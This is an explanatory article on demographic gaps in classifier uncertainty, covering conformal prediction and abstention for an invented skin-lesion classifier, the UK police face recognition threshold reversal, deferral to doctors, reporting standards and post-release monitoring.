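The guarantee depends on new patients coming from the same population as the calibration images. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025), the inclusion rate missed its target on tumour images from other hospitals, and when only the mix of diagnoses changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals brought the rate back to its target. The variant classifier has no dark-skin images to calibrate on, so its guarantee doesn't extend to dark-skinned patients.

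Even when the populations match, the guarantee holds only on average across all patients. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have light skin and 50 have dark skin. If the sets include the right diagnosis for 865 light-skinned patients (91%) and 35 dark-skinned ones (70%), the overall rate is 90%. The average can also hide differences between diagnoses. On HAM10000, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the sets met the overall target but included the right answer too rarely for melanoma and every other condition except harmless moles.

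Conformal prediction is also less useful when there are only two possible diagnoses, because the set "benign or malignant" gives a doctor no information. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that two very different systems can both include the correct diagnosis in 90% of their answers. Out of 100 cases, one system gives 80 correct single answers, ten wrong ones and ten sets containing both diagnoses. The other gives ten wrong single answers and 90 sets containing both. Single answers are right 89% of the time in the first system and never in the second, so a developer can't assume they are reliable.

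If the aim is to limit errors among answered cases, the recommended method chooses a confidence threshold to meet that limit, but it still needs enough images. With a threshold fixed in advance, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate on answered dark-skin cases is below 5% takes at least 59 answered images with no mistakes. At 63% coverage, that means about 94 images in total.

### Calibrating each group separately

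The simplest way to raise a low inclusion rate in one group is to calculate a separate cutoff for that group. A 90% target requires at least nine calibration images from the group, because with eight images the cutoff would have to be the ninth score in the ranking, and there are only eight. A 95% target requires at least 19 images, and a 99% target at least 99. With fewer images, the only way to keep the guarantee is to include every diagnosis.

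Those minimums are too low for practical use, because the inclusion rate still depends on which images the developer happens to have:

| Calibration images in the group | Likely inclusion rate with a 90% target |
|---|---|
| 9 | 72% to 99% |
| 50 | 83% to 96% |
| 500 | 88% to 92% |

Nine out of ten calibration sets would give a rate in the range shown. A separate cutoff for melanomas on dark skin would need this many melanomas, but the invented test set has only 12. Using them for calibration would leave none for testing.

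*Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) tested a separate cutoff for each Fitzpatrick type on photographs of 114 skin conditions. At a 90% target, the measured difference between types in how often the sets included the correct diagnosis fell only from 0.026 to 0.024. The same measure for the number of diagnoses per set rose from 3.5 to 9.7. The sets were largest for types I and VI, so doctors would have had more possibilities to sort through for those patients.

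Skin-type labels may not be necessary. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) reports a method that doesn't use them. On the same collection, it reduced the differences between skin types in how often the prediction set included the correct answer. It did as well as or better than separate cutoffs for each skin type, and its results varied less.

Equal rates for broad groups can hide differences within them. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) gives the example of women and men with equal inclusion rates but large disparities between occupations. For skin lesions, a 90% rate on dark skin could hide a much lower rate for lesions on the soles of the feet.

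Dividing patients into ever smaller groups doesn't lead to a useful guarantee for each person. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that when inputs vary continuously, such a guarantee without assumptions requires ranges of answers too wide to be useful. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes the same limit. No calibration image is exactly like the new one, so the data can't determine its diagnosis without an assumption, such as that similar images have similar diagnoses.

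### Whether prediction sets help everyone equally

A set that contains the right diagnosis is useful only if it helps someone choose correctly. Cresswell and colleagues tested this with 600 paid volunteers, who each answered 50 questions. Some had no help, while others saw ordinary conformal sets, sets calibrated separately by group, or sets made by another method. The table shows how much more the sets improved the odds of a correct answer for the group that benefited most than for the group that benefited least, as a ratio where 1 means equal benefit.

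| Task | Groups compared | Ordinary sets | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge occupation from a photograph | Four age categories | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Judge occupation from a biography | Women and men | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Judge emotion from speech | Women and men | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate calibration made the benefit less equal in every task. To raise the inclusion rate for a group the model performs worse on, the method has to add more answers to that group's sets, and longer lists help people less. In the photograph task, the largest difference in average set size between age categories rose from 0.75 answers to 3.16.

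*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more methods by using language models in place of people. Benefit tended to be more equal when set sizes were similar, and less equal when inclusion rates were equal. The language models matched the human experiments on which of two methods was less fair, but not on the size of the gap. For the speech task, separate calibration produced a 28% difference in benefit among people and a 79% difference among the language models. These results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

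Both teams recommend aiming for similar set sizes. This goal is doubtful for melanoma because a developer could meet it by omitting melanoma from more dark-skinned patients' sets. The volunteers also had to choose one answer, whereas a doctor who sees "harmless mole or melanoma" can order a biopsy. The inclusion rate for melanoma should come first, with set size reported beside it.

A set also doesn't show which of its members are more credible, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes. "Harmless mole or melanoma" could mean that melanoma is unlikely or almost certain. Adding percentages would help if they are accurate for dark skin, but one of the four clinicians Lu and colleagues interviewed wanted simple categories such as "uncertain" instead.

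### What happens to the refused patient

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that passing difficult cases to a doctor can increase existing disparities when a model is most uncertain about under-represented groups. Whether passing them on helps depends on how accurate the doctor is on those cases and how long the patients wait.

Doctors also make more mistakes on dark skin. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from single photographs. Dermatologists included the right disease among their top three diagnoses 38% of the time, and primary-care physicians 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on Fitzpatrick types V and VI than on types I to IV. The difference was seven points among primary-care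 physicians who saw mostly or only white patients.

AI suggestions raised the share of correct leading diagnoses on the eight main diseases from 27% to 36% among the dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among the primary-care physicians. Although the model was similarly accurate across skin types, its suggestions widened the primary-care physicians' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points. Groh and colleagues suggest that these physicians may know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Showing a general doctor the model's uncertain answer instead of withholding it is therefore not an easy way to avoid the drawbacks of abstention.

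Most of the photographs showed conditions such as eczema and Lyme disease, so the accuracy figures don't apply directly to melanoma. The doctors also couldn't examine the patients or ask them questions. If the model abstains, a patient who sees a dermatologist can have the lesion examined through a dermatoscope and, if necessary, biopsied. Deferral is most useful when it provides new information like this, which another person looking at the same photograph would not have.

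In the CAMEO test, whether deferral helps depends on the doctor's accuracy. Suppose a doctor would correctly diagnose 70% of the 37 lesions the balanced classifier refused, or about 26. Together with the classifier's 51 correct answers, that makes 77 out of 100, compared with 64 if the classifier answered every case. With the same doctor accuracy, deferral gives the classifier with the larger training set about 80 correct diagnoses, compared with 82 without it. Deferral raises the number of correct diagnoses only if the doctor is right on more than 35% of the cases the balanced classifier refuses, or more than 76% of those the other classifier refuses.

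Some referrals also don't lead to the right test. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, primary-care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer dark-skinned patients to a dermatologist. But both they and the dermatologists were less likely to recommend a biopsy on dark skin for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can be fatal. If the model abstains and a doctor then reassures the patient without ordering a biopsy, the patient may be no safer than if the model had given a wrong answer.

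Patients the model refuses also have to wait to see a dermatologist. *Deep learning models across the range of skin disease* cites an average wait of 36 days in the United States. If every refused patient waited that long and everyone else got an answer at once, the refusal rates in the CAMEO test would mean an average wait of about 13 days for dark-skinned patients and 2.5 days for patients like those in the ordinary test set. Attia and Mukherjee cite a median of 28.6 weeks in Canada from a general practitioner's referral to treatment, although that figure isn't specific to dermatology.

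A wait of several weeks matters little for a harmless mole but can be dangerous for a melanoma, and when the classifier abstains, the clinic has no prediction of which one the patient has. The clinic can reserve early appointments for these patients, but other patients will wait longer unless it also adds appointments.

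## How to decide on deployment and what to report

UK police faced a similar trade-off in 2024. Their face recognition system returns no candidate when every similarity score falls below a threshold. Police chiefs raised the threshold to prevent false matches, then lowered it a month later because officers were getting fewer leads.

### Face recognition on the Police National Database

UK police forces search some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV or a phone, and software from Cognitec returns the most similar custody photographs. A trained operator reviews them, and then an investigating officer does.

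The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software with photographs of 401 volunteers from actors' agencies and the police cadets. The testers searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and White women and men. The database held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914. If one of those 3,914 searches returned anyone, it counted as a false positive.

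| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Both the gap and how to describe it depend on the threshold. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference in false positive rates between Black and White people shrinks from 39 percentage points to about five, while the ratio grows from about 4 to more than 100. At 0.90 the false positives disappear, but a gap in missed matches appears. The software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people.

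The volunteers stated their own ethnicity, so the test did not measure skin tone. Dark skin alone probably does not explain the false positives, because the rate for Black men at the 0.80 threshold was only 0.4%. The rates are also imprecise. The standard error for Black women was 2.6 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 5% to 15%. The White rate of 0.04% comes from about 1,600 searches, so it probably reflects a single false positive. The difference between the groups is clear, but the ratio between their rates could easily be several times larger or smaller.

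Real searches are harder than these because the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the real database is about 100 times as large. If every additional custody photograph had the same chance of a false match, an overall false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19%.

### The threshold went up, then down

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold after police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council's documents say this significantly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The public learned of the test results only in December 2025.

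The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. However, the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the system reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the false positive gaps are large.

In remarks quoted by DESIblitz, the police lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to protect the public from people who could cause harm. This argument is serious because a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But the fall from 56% to 14% is in the share of searches that returned potential matches, whether right or wrong. If 30 of the 42 matches lost in every 100 searches were correct, the higher threshold seriously hampered investigations, but if only three were, it mainly saved officers from pursuing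 the wrong people. A force could check by following up a sample of the lost matches.

In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the UK's data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. She called this disappointing and asked for urgent clarity. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces, was harsher. It said forces had used the system without adequate safeguards and attributed the lack of known harm to individuals more to luck than to design.

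### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) says that the new algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance. This is encouraging, but the same could have been said of the old algorithm's false positives, because the laboratory found no statistically significant demographic differences in them at a setting of 0.85. A test with few false positives can't reliably detect a difference between groups. A setting that works on 180,000 photographs also may not work on 19 million.

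Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* gives more specific settings for its test of another company's product. The laboratory examined demographic differences at three thresholds, with databases of 1,800 and 18,000 photographs. It found no statistically significant differences at thresholds of 55 and 63, but this finding does not extend to the lowest threshold, 50.

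The Home Office planned to test the Idemia algorithm in operation in early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. The old algorithm was probably still in use during much of the police inspectorate's review. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, relayed the inspectors' findings in November. The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some officers relied too heavily on potential matches. Forces had made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one potential match.

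The government also intends to change the law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published in November, proposes specific powers and duties for police and an independent body to enforce standards.

### Who pays for closing a gap

The laboratory measured the gap well, but its measurements couldn't determine which threshold the police should use. A low threshold harms people in the custody database who may become suspects by mistake, while a high one harms victims whose cases go unsolved. Whoever chooses the threshold has to weigh these harms, and in 2024 the police chiefs did so without the public, the regulator or the people in the database knowing there was a choice.

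The demographic mix of searches also affects who is wrongly matched. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the ethnicity and sex of people arrested. Black women made up about 1% of arrests but 9% of the wrong candidates, while White men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. The estimate assumes a database with equal numbers from each group, so the real shares of wrong candidates would differ.

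If the lesion classifier misses a melanoma, the patient can die, while a false alarm causes worry and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy. The developer has several options, which can be combined.

Restricting use to tested groups prevents the classifier from giving dark-skinned patients answers of unknown quality, but it also denies them any benefit. If doctors miss many melanomas on dark skin, even a mediocre classifier might save lives, and a ban would widen the gap in care. A clinic would also have to judge each patient's skin tone before using the classifier, and people often disagree about tone. Restricting use by image quality is easier to justify, because a clinic can retake a blurred photograph. Police can often reject a poor image too, although they may have no other picture of the suspect.

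Lowering the threshold for everyone is a quick and easy way to catch more melanomas, but it also causes more false alarms. A developer needs data to choose the new threshold well, and with only 12 melanomas on dark skin in the test set, each one moves the measured detection rate by about eight percentage points.

The Home Office relies on human review more than any other safeguard. Review can work if the reviewer has evidence that the software lacked. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when US police held her for a carjacking after a false match, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists describes her case and warns that adding a human reviewer isn't enough, because face recognition is often more accurate than people and its errors occur on the hardest images. It counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked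 to false matches as of March 2026. Police should therefore require independent evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time of the crime, before making an arrest.

The effect of combining a doctor and a classifier depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a doctor refers 60% of melanomas on dark skin, the classifier flags 50%, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Melanomas referred | If the classifier flags none |
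|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 60% | 60% |
| Refer if either is suspicious | 80% | 60% |
| Refer only if both are suspicious | 30% | 0% |

A clinic can limit the harm the classifier does to patients with dark skin, even without knowing how accurate it is for them, by using it only to add referrals and never to cancel them. The clinic can apply this rule to everyone without recording skin tone, but it also leads to more referrals of harmless lesions. If the doctor refers 20% of harmless lesions and the classifier independently flags 10%, the combined rate is 28%. The protection disappears if doctors become less careful because they expect the classifier to catch what they miss.

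Delay makes sense when better evidence or a better system will arrive soon. Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A single hospital network could need decades to gather enough cases for a large test on melanoma in dark skin, so an open-ended delay there amounts to a refusal to deploy. A developer who proposes a delay should state what evidence would end it and when that evidence is likely to arrive.

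Deployment with monitoring is appropriate when a tool will probably help and people can detect and reverse its early failures. The US Food and Drug Administration took this approach in January 2024 when it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that uses light to help primary-care doctors check lesions for skin cancer. It required the manufacturer to test the device further after launch, including in groups that had contributed few melanomas to the original studies. Until those results are available, the device's accuracy is less certain for patients in these groups, and their doctors should tell them so.

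For the hypothetical lesion classifier, the best choice is probably to launch it as a tool that can only add referrals, with monitoring and a rule for stopping. The case for a pause is stronger if a clinic wants to use it to reassure patients, because a false "benign" could lead someone to miss the appointment that would have found the cancer.

### What to publish, and what the rules require

A report should give the counts, both kinds of error and the coverage for each skin-tone group, along with uncertainty intervals. It should also state the threshold in use and, for a database search, the size of the database. Finally, it should name the tone scale and state who assigned the labels and how often they agreed.

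Untested groups need their own entry, because a reader can easily mistake a missing row for a good result. The police test included 24 people in a "Mixed and Other" category but gave no separate results for them. It also did not separate East Asian people from other Asian people, although NIST has found very high false positive rates for East Asian women with one algorithm. Any claim about an untested group should state the assumption behind it, such as "irregular borders indicate melanoma equally well on all skin tones", and the evidence for that assumption.

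Current rules require part of this. ISO/IEC 19795-10, a 2024 international standard, covers how to measure and report differences in biometric performance between demographic groups, and how to assign people to those groups. It does not set a maximum acceptable gap. The laboratory's police test followed two older parts of the same series, on biometric testing in general. A tester can meet such standards and still leave the buyer to decide whether the results are good enough.

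The EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, to look for likely biases, and to identify gaps in the data and ways to address them. The Act sets no minimum number of images of melanoma on dark skin, for example, which leaves room for judgement when images are scarce. A clear account of the gap will therefore matter in any dispute. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, which include many kinds of face recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

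Medical device regulators focus more on clinical evidence. In 2021, US, Canadian and UK regulators jointly published principles stating that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance that recommends reporting performance for demographic subgroups. A manufacturer could follow these recommendations and still report uncertainty intervals so wide that they rule out almost nothing. This is one reason to publish the number of melanomas as well as the number of images.

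### Monitoring after release

A clinic can watch for some warning signs without needing diagnoses. Every month, it can compare across skin tones how often the system abstains, how often it flags a lesion and how many photographs are too dark. A sudden change in any of these figures might come from a new camera, a new mix of patients or a software fault.

Measuring errors requires outcomes, and these may be missing most often for the group the system serves worst. If the classifier flags a lesion, a biopsy usually reveals whether it was right. If it calls a melanoma benign, nobody learns of the mistake until a doctor finds the cancer some other way. Suppose each group has 20 melanomas, and later care uncovers three of the four misses on light skin but only three of the 12 on dark skin:

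| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 16 | 8 |
| Misses found later | 3 | 3 |
| Misses never found | 1 | 9 |
| Detection rate in the clinic's records | 84% | 73% |
| True detection rate | 80% | 40% |

The true gap is 40 points, but the clinic's records show only about 11. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the wrong figure more precise. Dark-skinned patients could easily have fewer recorded misses if they see dermatologists less often, or if doctors fail to recognise the disease.

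A clinic can reduce this problem by examining a random sample of patients whose lesions the classifier called benign. If it examines one in ten, each melanoma it finds represents about ten that the classifier missed. If the classifier missed only 12, though, the sample has a 28% chance of containing none of them. Matching patients to a cancer registry finds melanomas diagnosed elsewhere, but not undiagnosed ones. Doing both is better, and clinics should pool their results.

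Police records have a similar gap. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. CaraComp reports that the inspectors found police do not always log their use of the system. The regulator's audits also called for clearer records, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. A force that doesn't record why it dropped a suspect can't count its false matches or compare them by ethnicity.

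Monitoring also needs a stopping rule, set before launch. For example, the developer could pause the classifier if it labels as benign at least five of the first ten confirmed melanomas on dark skin for which it gives an answer. This rule has an 8% chance of pausing the classifier unnecessarily if its true miss rate is 25%, and an 83% chance of pausing it if the true rate is 60%. A hospital network with about 20 new melanomas a year among Black patients would need about nine months to collect ten such cases, even if every melanoma were submitted to the classifier and it gave an answer for two-thirds of them.

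### A one-page report for the invented classifier

This report covers the newer version of the classifier. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Test result | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| People, with one image each | 1,000 | 60 |
| Melanomas, all confirmed by biopsy | 200 | 12 |
| Wrong if it answers every case | 120, or 12% (10–14%) | 12, or 20% (12–32%) |
| Answered at the confidence cutoff in use | 800, or 80% (77–82%) | 40, or 67% (54–77%) |
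| Wrong among answered cases | 40, or 5% (4–7%) | 6, or 15% (7–29%) |
| Melanomas flagged, out of all melanomas | 150, or 75% (69–80%) | 6, or 50% (25–75%) |
| Harmless lesions flagged, out of all harmless lesions | 30, or 4% (3–5%) | 4, or 8% (3–20%) |

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Adding referrals to a dermatologist. A "benign" answer or no answer must never cancel or delay a referral. |
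| Skin-tone labels | Monk scale, with tones 1–5 counted as light and 6–10 as dark. Two trained annotators worked from photographs and agreed on the group for 1,031 of 1,060 people. A third settled the rest. |
| Training data | 950 light-skin and 50 dark-skin images from one hospital |
| Never tested | Tones 9 and 10; melanomas on the palms, soles or under the nails of dark-skinned people; children; phone photographs |
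| Claims about untested groups | None. Applying the dark-skin results to tones 9 and 10 would assume that melanoma looks the same to the camera on them as on tones 6–8, which nobody has checked. |
| Main uncertainty | The test included only 12 dark-skin melanomas, so the classifier may flag anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of them. |
| Monitoring | Monthly flag rates and coverage by tone; examination of a random tenth of patients with "benign" answers; yearly matching to the cancer registry |
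| Stopping rule | Pause if the classifier calls five of the first ten confirmed dark-skin melanomas benign, among cases it answered. |
| Responsibility | The clinical safety lead can stop use at any time and must publish a new report within 12 months. |

In the variant with no dark-skin images, every result in the dark-skin column would read "not tested". The stopping rule would provide the first evidence of how the classifier performs on these patients, unless the developer obtains a few biopsied cases before launch.
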